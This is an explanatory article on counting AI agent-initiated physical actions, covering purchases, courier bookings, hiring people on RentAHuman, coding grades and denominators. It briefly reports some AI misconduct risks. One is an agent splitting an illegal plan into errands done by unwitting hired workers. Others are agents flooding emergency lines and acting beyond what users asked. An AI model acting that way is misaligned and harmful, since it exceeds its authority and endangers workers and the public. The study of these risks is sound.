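# Measuring how often AI agents initiate real-world physical actions, as a forecasting indicator

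## How AI agents reach the physical world, and why count it

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that uses software tools to take actions, whereas an ordinary chatbot only produces text. Most of those actions, such as editing a file or looking something up, stay inside computers. Others lead to a physical act: a courier collects a parcel because an agent booked the collection, or a worker assembles furniture because an agent posted the job and paid for it. An agent-initiated physical action is a physical act that happens because an AI agent requested it. A running count of these actions could help people forecast how quickly AI systems are moving into ordinary economic life. The data needed for that count is spread across many separate companies.

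### From text to action

Today's agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot place an order by itself, so developers surround it with software that *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calls the harness. The harness lists the available tools for the model, carries out its requests and returns the results to it.

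A tool call is an agent's single use of an outside function, such as sending a message or placing an order. The model writes a short structured request that names the function and gives its inputs. For a courier booking, the inputs might be the pickup address, the delivery address and a three o'clock deadline. The harness passes the request to the courier firm's system, which makes or refuses the booking and returns an answer. The harness adds the answer to the text the model reads next, and the loop repeats until the task is finished or the model stops to ask a question.

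*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, notes that researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. It defines one as "an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions" and treats tool calls as the building blocks of agent behaviour. This approach is practical because a developer's logs record tool calls but don't directly record qualities such as independence.

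The request often travels through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. For example, a courier firm's API lets a program book a delivery by sending a structured message instead of filling in the form on the firm's web page. These requests are convenient to count because, as Zhu and Cai point out, an API call specifies the operation, and the service can check who is calling and keep a record.

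Every firm's API is different, so developers used to write a new connection for each one. Anthropic's November 2024 announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, offered a common standard, now widely known as MCP. A firm or a volunteer writes an MCP server, a small program that offers one or more tools, and any agent application that supports the standard can connect to it. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found 177,436 tools on public MCP servers by February 2026. About two-thirds of them are for software development and other IT work, so most have nothing to do with handling physical goods.

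An agent can also order from a shop without APIs or MCP, by using a web browser to click through the shop's ordinary pages. The shop may have no easy way to tell that order from a person's.

### Three errands and their records

Suppose the manager of a small office gives an agent a company card, the office's logins and a single instruction to keep the office supplied for no more than £200 a week.

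On Monday the agent sees in the stock spreadsheet that coffee is running low and orders two kilos of beans. It uses a checkout standard that the payment company Stripe built with OpenAI and Meta, according to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*. The agent opens a checkout session, adds the goods, the address and a delivery option, and completes the session by passing on a payment token, which replaces the card number. Under the rules on the standard's own site, *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, the shop then processes the payment through its own provider, creates the order in its own system and returns a status and a link to the order. The shop remains the seller. Automatic updates follow when the order is shipped, delivered or, if something goes wrong, refunded.

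On Tuesday the coffee grinder breaks. The agent uses a courier firm's API to send it to a repair workshop across town. Nobody buys goods this time, but a driver scans the parcel at collection and the workshop signs for it.

An AI agent can act in the physical world by hiring a person. Suppose a manager's agent needs someone to put up a shelf. It logs in to a labour platform under the manager's account, posts the job, answers applicants' questions and picks a worker. She puts up the shelf and uploads a photograph, and the agent releases her payment. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a similar process, in which the user has to hand over card details or a login before the agent can message workers, fill in forms and pay. Its examples include Fiverr and Upwork, which were built for human customers, and RentAHuman, a newer marketplace built for agents. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*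 page lists picking up supplies among the jobs.

The three errands leave records with six kinds of organisation.

| Who holds the record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the AI model | The model's requests for all three errands, and the text around them | Whether the driver came or the shelf is up |
| Tool provider (for example, the operator of an MCP server) | The incoming call, its time, the account and the reply | The manager's original instruction |
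| Marketplace | The shelf job, the messages, the worker's acceptance, the photograph and the payout | Whether a person or an agent wrote the listing |
| Payment network | Amounts, payees and times; the agent's identity if someone registered it | What physical work the money paid for |
| Shop | The coffee order, the address and the dispatch | What placed the order, if it came through the ordinary web page |
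| Courier | Bookings, collections and proof of delivery | For the coffee parcel, any sign that an agent was involved |

The tool provider may be the shop, the courier or a third party. It can also be a program on the office's own computer, in which case no outside firm holds that log. The coffee may appear in as many as five of the six rows, so someone who added the files together could count one delivery five times. A count could also miss the shelf, because the only evidence that it exists is a photograph in the marketplace's files. A count also needs rules for how far the manager's single instruction covers each errand, and for whether an errand counts when the agent requests it or when somebody has done it.

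### Hired people, deliveries, purchases, and robots apart

Software without a body can get physical things done by hiring people, arranging deliveries or making purchases. These three routes overlap, since most purchases of goods end in a delivery, but different firms keep the records for each, and the records have different gaps. Krook argues that researchers have neglected hiring. He says earlier work assumed that AI could not do physical tasks, or would need advanced robotics to do them. An agent with a credit card can already hire someone to drive, lift things and report whether food smells bad.

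Robots and other machines that an agent controls directly are a fourth route, and they should be counted separately. NIST, the US standards institute, made a similar distinction in *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published in August 2025 after a workshop with about 140 experts. The document sorts agents' tools by function and lists robotic arms and laboratory equipment as "physical extensions", separate from "human interaction", such as phone calls.

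The better reason for a separate tally is that agents controlling machines can generate far more actions per task. An order for coffee is one request, one payment and one parcel. An agent that runs a laboratory arm may send hundreds of commands in one experiment, with no payment and no second party who could refuse or confirm any of them. In a single total, the commands from one busy laboratory could outnumber every coffee order in a city. Robots also fail in their own ways, and Zhu and Cai list uncertain sensing, movement errors and wear. This fourth tally may not stay small, since in August 2026 Anthropic previewed a Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification for agents to operate physical devices, with research laboratories and advanced manufacturers as its first users.

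### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Economists classify indicators by whether they change before, at the same time as, or after the outcome of interest. In house building, applications for building permits are a leading indicator because they rise some months before construction starts. Hours worked on building sites are a coincident indicator because they rise and fall with construction. Property-tax receipts from new homes are a lagging indicator because they rise only once the homes are finished. The classification depends on the outcome, because permit applications rise before construction but after a cut in mortgage rates.

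Nobody can say whether the number of errands booked by agents is a leading indicator until someone names a target outcome, a later and separately measured event or quantity that the count is supposed to predict. The count is almost by definition a coincident indicator of agents' own physical activity. It might be a leading indicator of something else, such as complaints to labour platforms or the share of household shopping that agents handle, but only a test against later data can show whether it is.

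Evidence from earlier in the chain is more likely to change first. In an example from Stein, a volunteer-made MCP server for Google Calendar appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub on 5 December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to its own assistant in April 2025 and eight months before OpenAI did so in August. This is a single case, however, and a calendar connection was an obvious thing to build. The example doesn't show how many published tools never reached a wider public. Even a tool that many people download may go unused, since a download records an installation and not a call. Incident reports are at the other end of the chain and arrive after the harm, often well after it.

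### What different users want from the count

Forecasters want a trend, so they can use a source that misses most of the activity as long as the proportion it misses stays the same. If a marketplace consistently handles a tenth of all agent-booked jobs, its bookings will double when the total doubles. But if its share grows from a tenth to a third in a year when the total doesn't change, its bookings will more than triple, which could be mistaken for rapid growth in agent activity.

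Regulators want a warning of harm, so the types of task agents carry out matter more to them than the total. A thousand extra coffee orders would not be a concern. Stein raises the possibility that agents with phone-calling tools could flood emergency lines designed for human callers. Krook worries that an agent could split an illegal plan into errands and hire people who might not know what they were part of. He calls this a problem of "many hands", in which so many parties contribute to a harm that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Either danger could grow while the overall count barely changed, so regulators quickly need counts for each type of task.

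Payment authorities want to know what share of transactions agents carry out. Stein, whose monitoring of tools formed part of a collaboration with the Bank of England, proposes tracking that share, along with how concentrated agent actions are in particular markets or hours and how much agents move together. A visible cause of this interest is the growth in public MCP servers with tools that can execute payments, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. By July 2026, the UK Government's *Modernising payment services consultation* described agents that find products, compare options, start purchases and complete payment.

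Agents' share of activity can change with the choice of denominator, the total against which their activity is measured. In *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Munday (2026) expects agents to make more payments, and smaller ones, than people do. If agents made 100 payments of £2 while people made 900 of £40, agents would account for 10% of payments by number and about half of one per cent by value. An authority worried about overloaded systems would want the share by number, while one worried about money at risk would want the share by value.

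### Nobody holds the whole chain

No single organisation can give these users what they want. Anthropic's study shows how much even a model's developer misses. It drew on nearly a million tool calls from the company's public API. The company could not reliably link separate requests into one session, so the office manager's three errands would probably look like unrelated calls from unknown agents. It could not tell whether anyone carried out the financial trades that Claude ordered, and its classifications did not separate real use from tests. It also could not see agents built on other companies' models. The agent's own log entry that the shelf is finished would not help much either. Zhu and Cai call success "verifiable" only if someone can check it against evidence outside the model's own account.

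Payment networks are developing better records of agents' purchases. *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (Fourez, 2025) describes how Mastercard, where Fourez is chief digital officer, registers agents and issues them tokens that mark each transaction as an agent's. The accompanying data can include the contents of the basket, the spending limit and whether the agent acted alone or only assisted. In principle, this would be the fullest record of an agent's purchase held by any one party. But it covers only registered agents on one network, and Munday notes that some identity standards work only with particular card schemes. It would miss purchases by an agent that types the manager's ordinary card number into an ordinary checkout page.

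Shops are partly guessing which orders come from agents. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* reports that 58% of UK merchants have observed agent transactions on their platforms, but also that standards for detecting them are limited. The figure is better evidence of what merchants believe than of what agents bought. Couriers and hired workers carry out the physical act but are the furthest removed from the agent. The driver who brings the coffee has proof of delivery but no reason to suspect that software placed the order. Only the office manager could follow all three errands from instruction to result, and only for her own office.

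Munday asks whether a central body should require agents to be identified, much as banks must identify their customers. This would link an office's coffee order to its payment, whichever card the office used, but it would not show whether a physical job, such as putting up a shelf, had been done.

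## Deciding what counts as one action

No published standard defines which of the office's three errands count, or at what point they count. The labels and cut-offs in the procedure below are proposals, and anyone who uses them should expect to revise them after coding a few hundred real records.

### A coding procedure

The first step is to record whether an AI agent was involved, as yes, no or unknown. A yes requires evidence, such as a developer's log of the tool call or a payment token registered to an agent. A request through a programmatic channel (an API or MCP connection, with no person using the web page) suggests an agent but doesn't prove one, because people can use API keys too. Ordinary automation counts as a no, because a model must have chosen the tool call. US law uses a much wider category. The definition in Justia's *§7006. Definitions* (2021) covers any automated means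 "used independently to initiate an action" without a person's review at the time, so a timer that reorders printer ink would qualify.

The agent must also have made the request itself. If it only drafted a listing that a person posted, or recommended a kettle that a person bought, the person initiated the action.

When the agent did make the request, its grade depends on what a person had asked for. The action is instructed if a person named it specifically, as in "order two kilos of the usual beans today". It is delegated if a person set a goal and the agent chose the action, as in "we're low on coffee, sort it out". It falls under a standing mandate if the agent acted on a continuing assignment with no new request, as the office agent did when it noticed the coffee running low. Coders should try the grades in that order and use the first that fits. If an agent is told to buy the same beans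 every Monday, each purchase is instructed, however long the arrangement lasts, because the agent has nothing to decide.

Approval and permission each need their own field. If the agent picks the beans and the manager taps "approve", the agent still chose the action, and the grade is delegated. The instruction to keep the office supplied may not cover repairing a grinder, but if the agent books the courier anyway, the booking counts under the standing mandate, with a flag for doubtful authority. Excluding such bookings would remove the cases that a regulator wants to see.

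Coders will disagree about whether a person's instruction covers a given action. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, had three computer-science students judge whether an agent should act or check with its user first in 156 short scenarios. In twelve pairs of scenarios, only the request differed. For example, the same calendar edit followed either an instruction to move the meeting or an instruction to look for clashes and report back. The share of votes for acting fell from 80.6% when the user had asked for the action to 52.8% when nobody had, yet most of the students still favoured acting in eight of the twelve unrequested cases. Their overall agreement on whether to act was 0.543 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The students judged permission rather than initiation, so this figure is only an indirect guide, but it is low enough that two people should code every record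 and publish how often they agree.

Software could do the grading more cheaply, but overall accuracy is a poor test of it. Pochampally wrote a crude keyword rule that matched the students' answers more often than eight of ten AI models did. Yet when two records differed only in the instruction, the rule's answer changed in just 9 of 48 pairs. Anyone who automates the grading should test it on pairs like these.

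Next, an act counts as physical if fulfilling the request requires someone or something to handle, move or alter a material thing, or to be in a particular place. Running computers doesn't count. People apply this kind of test consistently. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), two people independently marked whether listings, nearly all from RentAHuman, required action in the physical world, and their agreement was 0.96 on a similar scale. An automatic keyword rule did worse. It flagged 425 of the 779 listings that advertised a task, but human reviewers removed 114 of those and added 67 that the rule had missed.

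Finally, record the furthest stage that the evidence supports, with a date for each stage:

- Requested: the agent sent the order or posted the job.
- Accepted: a shop, courier or worker agreed to do it.
- Performed: whoever did the work reported it done.
- Confirmed: evidence that someone else can check, such as a recipient's signature or a video, supports that report.

A platform's own status labels don't reliably show whether an action took place. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, found that 35 of 37 RentAHuman listings marked "completed" showed no worker in any of the available slots, since a requester can close a listing by hand. How an action is classified also depends on the kind of proof, of which YeckehZaare's codebook has eleven, from written text to location and purchase receipts. A worker's message that a shelf is up supports "performed",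 whereas a photograph of the shelf supports "confirmed".

### Comparison with published autonomy scales

Most published scales rate an agent, but this count needs a grade for each action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and the agent helps on demand. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck or needs sign-off on something consequential. An observer can only watch the agent or switch it off. The paper treats the level as a choice developers make separately from how capable the agent is.

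A single agent can therefore produce actions of all three grades. If the manager is the approver, the office agent carries out an instructed action on the day she names the beans and a standing-mandate action the following week. The five levels are better suited to deciding how closely to supervise an agent before it runs, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses them this way.

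Feng and colleagues also define the user as whoever issues the initial request, who can be another AI. Suppose the office agent passes the coffee order to a specialist buying agent and names the beans. A coder who looked only at the second agent would grade the purchase as "instructed". The coder should instead base the grade on what the last person in the chain asked for, which was only to keep the office supplied.

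Some scales combine several properties in one ranking. One scale collected in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) runs from a system that can do a single automated task to one that does every task without oversight, so it combines range with supervision. Zhu and Cai object to ranking agents on a single scale for this reason, and separate delegated authority (what an agent may change and with whose permission) from temporal persistence (whether its goals and credentials last beyond one task). The same objection applies to the three grades, because the step from instructed to delegated adds discretion, while the step to a standing mandate adds persistence. Coders can reduce this problem by recording who chose the action and when a person last asked for anything, then working out the grade from those two fields.

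Reading an agent's code is a cheaper way to score its autonomy than running it. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this on ten applications that use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. Three researchers rated each application lower, middle or higher on five attributes: the actions it could take, the environment it ran in, how its agents were coordinated, whether it consulted a person, and whether anyone could monitor it. They used particular settings in the code to guide the ratings. For consulting a person, for instance, they rated an application's autonomy lower if its human-input setting was "always" and higher if it was "never", and seven of the ten were rated higher.

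The raters' overall agreement was a respectable 0.64, but it fell to 0.30 for actions, the attribute that matters most here. Developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks, so it is hard to tell from the code what an application can do. Code inspection could still help estimate how many open-source agents can place an order, but it cannot show whether any did or what the user had asked for. Interviewing the model is no more reliable, since Pochampally found that every model tested stopped to ask the user less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. For one model, the rate dropped from 47.5% to 4.2%.

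Payment records come closer to grading single actions. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by agents, has two modes. In direct mode, the user sees the exact basket and signs for it. In autonomous mode, the user signs a set of limits and leaves, and the agent later signs for a basket that fits them. The signature on the final purchase shows whether a person approved it. AP2's *Flow Examples* explains that a merchant can bring the user back to approve a basket that the limits don't settle, so coders should use that signature rather than the mode in which the purchase began.

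However, the modes do not match the grades. Direct mode includes both the manager who named the beans and the manager who approved the agent's choice. Autonomous mode includes both delegated purchases and purchases under a standing mandate. AP2's receipts also stop at the accepted stage. They record that the merchant took the order and that the payment went through, but a courier's proof of delivery has to come from another source.

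### Six cases

The Hungarian artist Peter Weiler wanted to try RentAHuman, so he offered $70 for someone to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job." Someone was photographed doing so in October 2026. In *Hire a human*, Pérez Colomé (2026) describes the offer as coming from Weiler himself. On that evidence, no agent was involved, so the sign was wrong and the act doesn't count. Proof that Weiler had an agent post the job would change the answer. We can't tell from the platform's name whether an agent posted a job, since its founder told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from "humans who run or use agents".

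The Barcelona case has better evidence that an agent was involved, but weaker evidence that a physical action took place. In February 2026, an account called Clawdia, connected through MCP, asked for someone to bring a cold soft drink to a particular man at the door of a named venue at exactly 19:30. Mehta and Deshkumar describe this as a complete pipeline from API to physical world, but they report no delivery. They also concede that a human may have been behind the account, and RentAHuman's label doesn't help because every MCP listing in their sample was labeled "human". The grade is also unknown, since somebody may have dictated every detail to the agent or only asked it to do something nice for a friend.

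In Porto, a listing offered €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of City Hall for ten minutes and recording a video. Pérez Colomé reports that someone did it and that the listing gave no motive. The obstacle to counting this as an agent's action is that nothing shows whether an agent or a person made the offer. The missing motive doesn't matter, because a pointless act counts as much as a useful one.

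The other three cases are invented. One is a monthly coffee subscription, which can be coded in three ways. If a manager signed up for it herself, no agent initiated anything. If the agent signed up, it made one request, and the shop's billing system handles the later orders. If the agent checks the stock each month and reorders, each order is a new action under a standing mandate.

An agent that buys a software licence has made a purchase but caused no physical action, however much the licence cost.

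A restaurant booking is the hardest of the six to classify. The restaurant keeps a table free, but the guests decide whether to come and what the kitchen cooks. A reasonable rule is to count a booking only if it commits the restaurant to specific work, such as a pre-ordered meal for twelve.

| Case | Agent involved? | Grade | Physical? | Furthest stage shown | Strict count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
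| Budapest sign | No evidence of one | None | Yes | Confirmed | No |
| Barcelona drink | Probably | Unknown | Yes | Requested | No |
| Porto circles | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Performed | No |
| Coffee, reordered monthly by the agent and signed for | Yes | Standing mandate | Yes | Confirmed | Yes, each order |
| Software licence | Yes | Delegated | No | Accepted | No |
| Table for four at a named restaurant | Yes | Instructed | Borderline | Accepted | No |

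None of the three real cases passes the strict test. Although they are vivid, including them because they came from RentAHuman would make the count a measure of publicity rather than of how often AI agents initiate physical actions.

### Listings, workers and parcels

Once someone accepts an agent's request, each agreement with one performer for one job should count as one action. Suppose an agent posts a listing for 500 people to photograph their local bus stop, 40 workers accept and 30 send photographs. That counts as one request with 500 places and 40 accepted actions, 30 of them confirmed. The acceptance rate is 40 out of 500, or 8%, so the file must record the number of places as well as the number of listings.

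An order that arrives in three parcels counts as one action, because the agent made one agreement with one shop and the warehouse decided how to pack it. A basket of goods from three independent sellers counts as three actions. Booking a courier counts as an action if the agent does it, but not if the shop does. If the agent sends the same booking three times because the connection keeps failing, the three tool calls count as one action.

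The choice of unit can affect the count more than any real trend. Mehta and Deshkumar collected 303 RentAHuman listings with 12,049 places for workers, about forty times as many. The site's homepage advertised 12,049 "total bounties" on the same day. They infer that this was the number of places, though they couldn't confirm it. Anyone who compared that figure with a later count of listings would see a large drop even if activity hadn't changed. Many of the places were also for social-media tasks, such as following an account, which wouldn't count as physical actions.

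Payment authorizations raise the same difficulty. The indicator should count purchases rather than authorizations, because AP2's *Payment Mandate* has a setting that lets an agent reuse one authorization many times. A year of monthly coffee orders might therefore appear as one authorization and twelve purchases.

### Choosing a denominator

Suppose agents place 100 orders for physical goods in one year and 150 in the next. The raw count rises by half. The table divides each year's count by each of four denominators, using invented figures.

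| Denominator | Year 1 | Year 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orders for goods | 100 of 10,000 (1%) | 150 of 12,000 (1.25%) | Growth |
| All tool calls | 100 of 50,000 (0.2%) | 150 of 150,000 (0.1%) | Halved |
| Active agents | 100 by 50 agents (2 each) | 150 by 100 agents (1.5 each) | Decline |
| Money spent on goods | £4,000 of £400,000 (1%) | £4,500 of £500,000 (0.9%) | Slight decline |

Each row is correct. Agents handled a larger share of orders but bought cheaper things, so their share of spending fell. Tool calls tripled, perhaps because developers used agents for more programming, and that lowered orders' share of tool calls without reducing the number of orders.

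The total number of orders is the best denominator for measuring how far agents have entered ordinary commerce. It must cover the same kinds of transaction as the numerator, so a count that excludes software licences needs a total that excludes them too, and a count of hired jobs needs a total of all hired jobs. Using agents' total tool calls as the denominator measures something narrower, whether agents' own activity is shifting towards the physical world. Only developers and tool providers can supply that total, and it would change if they split tasks into calls differently.

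The number of active agents is the weakest of the four denominators, because one request can start several agents. Cihon and colleagues describe an AutoGen feature that can create sub-agents without limit to complete a task. If an update made the office agent use ten sub-agents to buy the same coffee, orders per agent would fall by 90%. The number of accounts that placed at least one order is steadier, although one company may hold several accounts. Forecasters should choose a denominator before the figures come in and report the raw count beside the ratio.

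### A narrow count or a broad one

A narrow definition would count only confirmed physical acts where there is proof of an agent and the agent chose the action. Each case would be hard to dispute, but the count would be small and late, and would depend heavily on record-keeping. Suppose a marketplace receives 1,000 requests through programmatic channels, of which 600 show evidence of an agent. Of those, 300 are for physical acts, 120 of which are accepted and 40 confirmed. All 40 were delegated or under a standing mandate, so the narrow count is 40. If the marketplace starts requiring photographs as confirmation the next year, the count could double without any change in what agents do.

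The broad count would include all 1,000 listings. It is available immediately and would pick up an early surge, but it includes listings posted by people with API keys, jobs that nobody took, and tasks with no physical part. It is also easy to inflate, since one enthusiast with a script could post hundreds of listings in an afternoon.

It is better to count all three grades of action and show the split wherever someone can see the instruction. The argument for leaving out instructed actions is that an agent that orders exactly what it was told to order is close to a voice-operated order form, so counting its orders may measure convenience more than autonomy. But leaving them out requires separating them from delegated actions, which only users or someone with access to developers' logs could do. Without the split, a steady total could hide a move from instructed orders to standing mandates,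 which would be a large change in how people use agents.

For a forecaster's main series, the most practical choice between the two extremes is to count physical actions of any grade that show evidence of an agent and that another party has accepted. In the example, this gives 120. Nobody can inflate this count just by posting requests, and shops and couriers routinely record acceptances. Regulators should also count requests, because a courier's refusal to carry something hazardous for an agent is a warning that the accepted count would miss.

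## Counting the tasks agents hire people to do

A marketplace's job listings are the easiest record of hired work to collect, because anyone can read them without asking a company for data. Two studies used listings from RentAHuman. In February 2026, Mehta and Deshkumar found that 32.7% of the listings came through programmatic channels. YeckehZaare found that 9.2% of the listings collected on 31 May carried an agent or bot label. Neither percentage measures how many physical jobs agents gave to people, but the underlying data allow a rough count.

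### How a job gets onto RentAHuman

Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman on 1 February 2026. According to Becher's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* (2026), workers list their location, skills and hourly rate, and an agent can either message one of them or post a job for people to apply for. The site calls a posted job a "bounty". Examples in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) include checking that a shop's address exists, and finding and watering a tree that looks thirsty.

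People can post jobs too, through the ordinary web page. heise online's *Rent a human* noted in the site's first month that both humans and agents were writing requests. Liteplo says that people still post most of them. He told Pérez Colomé that the site can tell people from agents because users "identify themselves", so the distinction relies on self-reporting.

According to the instructions for RentAHuman's MCP server, an agent can open an account without a person's help, using a name and an email address, or link itself to a person's account with a pairing code. When an agent on a standard account hires someone directly, it receives a link to a Stripe payment page. Only enterprise accounts can skip this step and pay after the work is done. So a person will often have approved the spending, even if the agent wrote the job and picked the worker.

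### What the access channel shows

Mehta and Deshkumar queried the site's public API on 20 February and received 303 listings. Each listing included an account identifier whose prefix depended on how the poster had connected. They reason that the site's server assigns this prefix, so a poster can't simply choose a different one.

| Prefix | Channel | Listings | Distinct identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
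| agent_ | MCP | 47 (15.5%) | 10 |
| apikey_ | API key | 52 (17.2%) | 18 |
| user_ | Web page | 204 (67.3%) | Not given |

The MCP and API listings add up to 99, or 32.7%. The paper calls this a lower bound because an agent that clicks through the website in a browser gets the web prefix. It is a lower bound for software in general, but the share of listings from agents could be higher or lower, because a developer's script that posts the same job every morning also gets an API prefix.

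An MCP connection is better evidence of an agent than an API key, because people rarely use MCP outside AI applications. A cautious analyst might therefore start from 15.5%. The split between MCP connections and API keys may still be imprecise, because an agent that registers itself receives both an agent identifier and an API key.

Five accounts posted 49 of the 99 programmatic listings. The busiest posted 20 through MCP, under the display names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor". AnalogLabor is also the name of a rival marketplace where agents hire people, so someone connected with it may have run the account. Without those 20 listings, the programmatic share falls to 27.9%. Ten MCP identifiers may also represent fewer than ten agents, because one installation of RentAHuman's software can hold several identities.

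### What posting patterns show

Mehta and Deshkumar knew that a prefix couldn't prove automation, so they looked for it in how the listings were posted and written.

The first test measured the time between consecutive listings in each channel. The median gap was 240 seconds for programmatic listings and 2,021 seconds, or about 34 minutes, for web listings. Programmatic gaps were shorter even though there were half as many programmatic listings over the same fortnight, which would have produced longer gaps if posting were evenly spaced. The busiest MCP account had a median gap of 28 seconds. Gaps of under a minute made up 41.8% of programmatic gaps and 16.7% of web gaps. Some of those web posters may have been using software, but this test can't distinguish them from strangers who happened to post at about the same time.

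The researchers then compared the posts' titles with a standard text-matching function and grouped those that scored above 0.7 for similarity, where 1 means identical. This produced 55 groups of near-duplicates, several of which came from single programmatic accounts that kept posting variants of the same job. Near-duplicate titles are weak evidence of automation on their own, since a person can also copy and paste.

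The most convincing sign of automation was the callback address, a web address where a program receives the worker's results. One set of listings gave the address 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses to refer to itself. A worker who followed the link would have reached their own machine, so a person probably did not read the listings carefully before they went up. But the job was to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. It didn't require anyone to go anywhere or handle anything, so the clearest case of automation in the sample does not count as a physical action.

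All of these tests would also flag ordinary automation. A script that submits a fixed block of text on a timer would post quickly, repeat itself and collect results through a callback address. The tests would miss an agent that posted one carefully worded job a month. The patterns are useful for choosing which listings to examine more closely, but not for classifying them.

Private messages might be more revealing. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* recounts how Reece Rogers, a *WIRED* reporter, hesitated over a $110 job delivering flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic. An agent called Adi sent him ten messages in 24 hours. Normally, only the worker and the platform would have those messages. The messages can also mislead, because according to Becher, Rogers found that company founders were micromanaging supposedly autonomous bots to promote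 their start-ups.

heise online describes an analysis by the researcher Ning Li, which found that humans posing as agents had probably written many of the posts on Moltbook, a social network reserved for AI agents. People could easily pose as agents on a marketplace that advertises itself as a place where AI hires humans, too, either as a joke or for marketing.

### What the platform's label shows

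Each RentAHuman listing also has a field for the type of requester. In February, 300 of the 303 listings had "human" in this field, including all 99 that came through programmatic channels. Two had "other" and one had "founder". A count of agent postings based on this field would therefore have been zero.

The field's accuracy depends on who or what fills it in. In the examples in RentAHuman's instructions, the agent's own software supplies the value when it posts a job, and nothing in them describes a check of that value. YeckehZaare likewise warns that the labels come from users or the platform and cannot establish who controlled a task.

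By 31 May the labels had become more varied. Of the 779 listings that YeckehZaare analysed, 676 were labelled as human, 72 as agent or bot, and 31 as "other". Agents may have become more active since February, but more of them may also have started to fill in the field, or the site may have changed its default.

The 72 agent-labelled listings came from only 20 displayed names, and one name accounted for 36 of the listings. The same name appeared on 13 listings with a human label. Several users may have shared the name, or one requester may have used both labels. How this name is interpreted therefore affects half of the apparent agent activity on the site.

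### From listings to a count

YeckehZaare's study is the better model for building a count because people read every listing in full. The searches returned 981 records, all but one from RentAHuman. Removing promotional posts, offers of services and records that contained no task left 779 jobs. The coders then marked the jobs that required physical action.

| Step | Listings |
|---|---|
| Records returned by the searches | 981 |
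| Jobs for a worker to do | 779 |
| Jobs that required physical action | 378 (48.5%) |
| Physical jobs with an agent or bot label | 54 |
| Those that a worker accepted | Not published |

Of the 72 agent-labelled listings, 75% asked for physical action, which gives the count of 54. This very small number is probably the closest thing to a public count of agents' physical requests on RentAHuman between its launch and the end of May. It depends entirely on an unverified label, and a count based on account prefixes might be quite different.

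A smaller share of human-labelled listings, 44.7%, called for physical action. We'd expect this if agents mainly hire people for things they can't do themselves. But 30 of the 72 agent-labelled listings were for research fieldwork, and they were posted under so few names that YeckehZaare doesn't treat the difference as confirmed.

Of the 779 jobs, 404 had already been cancelled. YeckehZaare keeps these as advertised requests, which is right for a count at the requested stage. A count of accepted jobs should include only those, if any, that were cancelled after the requester hired someone. At the same cancellation rate, about 28 of the 54 physical jobs would have been cancelled.

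The February data doesn't support even this rough calculation. Mehta and Deshkumar report 14 on-site jobs, or 8.3%. Fourteen is 4.6% of all 303 listings but 8.3% of the 168 that were still open, so they probably counted on-site jobs only among the open listings. They don't report how many of the 14 came through programmatic channels, so the number of open, on-site, programmatic listings could be anything from zero to 14.

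A new series could avoid most of these problems by saving every listing, including cancelled ones, at the same hour each week. Weekly collection matters because the API omits hidden and deleted listings, so a job that appears and disappears between two collections is lost. Each record should include the account prefix, requester label, creation date, status, type of task, and number of places offered and filled. The type of task is worth recording because Mehta and Deshkumar found that some requesters sought help on the site with fraud and other abuse. People should then decide which jobs are physical. The published figures should show how often the prefix and label agree, and what share of the listings came from the largest poster.

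A program that collects only bounties will still miss direct bookings, which have a separate endpoint in the site's API, as API Evangelist's *Rentahuman Bookings API* shows. Under RentAHuman's rules, a direct booking made with a valid API key is marked "confirmed" as soon as it is created, so researchers should classify it as requested until there is some sign that the worker agreed.

A payout doesn't prove the work was done either. In one example in the same instructions, payment for a set of product photographs goes to the worker automatically two days after the deadline if the requester does nothing.

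### Why 32.7% and 9.2% are not a trend

Measured by label, agents' share of RentAHuman listings rose from zero in February to 9.2% in May. The two studies' figures of about a third in February and less than a tenth in May aren't comparable, because the first uses the access channel and the second uses the label. Nobody has published the channel split for May, so we can't compare the two dates by channel.

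The two sets of listings also differ. Mehta and Deshkumar kept everything the API returned, while YeckehZaare first removed 202 records that weren't jobs. The February listings cover the site's noisy first weeks, and 57.1% of them date from 5 to 9 February. The programmatic share fell from an implied 39% or so in launch week to 24.3% afterwards. This is the only like-for-like comparison over time in either study, and it covers about two weeks.

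A few posters could change the May figure too. It drops from 9.2% to about 5% when we exclude listings under the one poster name that appears on half of the agent-labelled listings.

Even the total number of listings is hard to compare. After launch week, new listings settled at roughly 10 to 15 a day. At that rate, the total would have grown from 303 to at least 1,300 in the 100 days to 31 May, but YeckehZaare's searches returned only 981 records. Posting may have slowed, requesters may have deleted old jobs, or the searches may have missed some listings. YeckehZaare reports that some searches failed, including every one limited to the recruiting category.

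The figures for physical work, 4.6% of listings in February and 48.5% in May, also don't seem comparable. The February figure seems to come from the location settings on each listing, whereas the May figure comes from people reading the text. A job open to workers anywhere in the world can still involve going outdoors, for example to water a tree.

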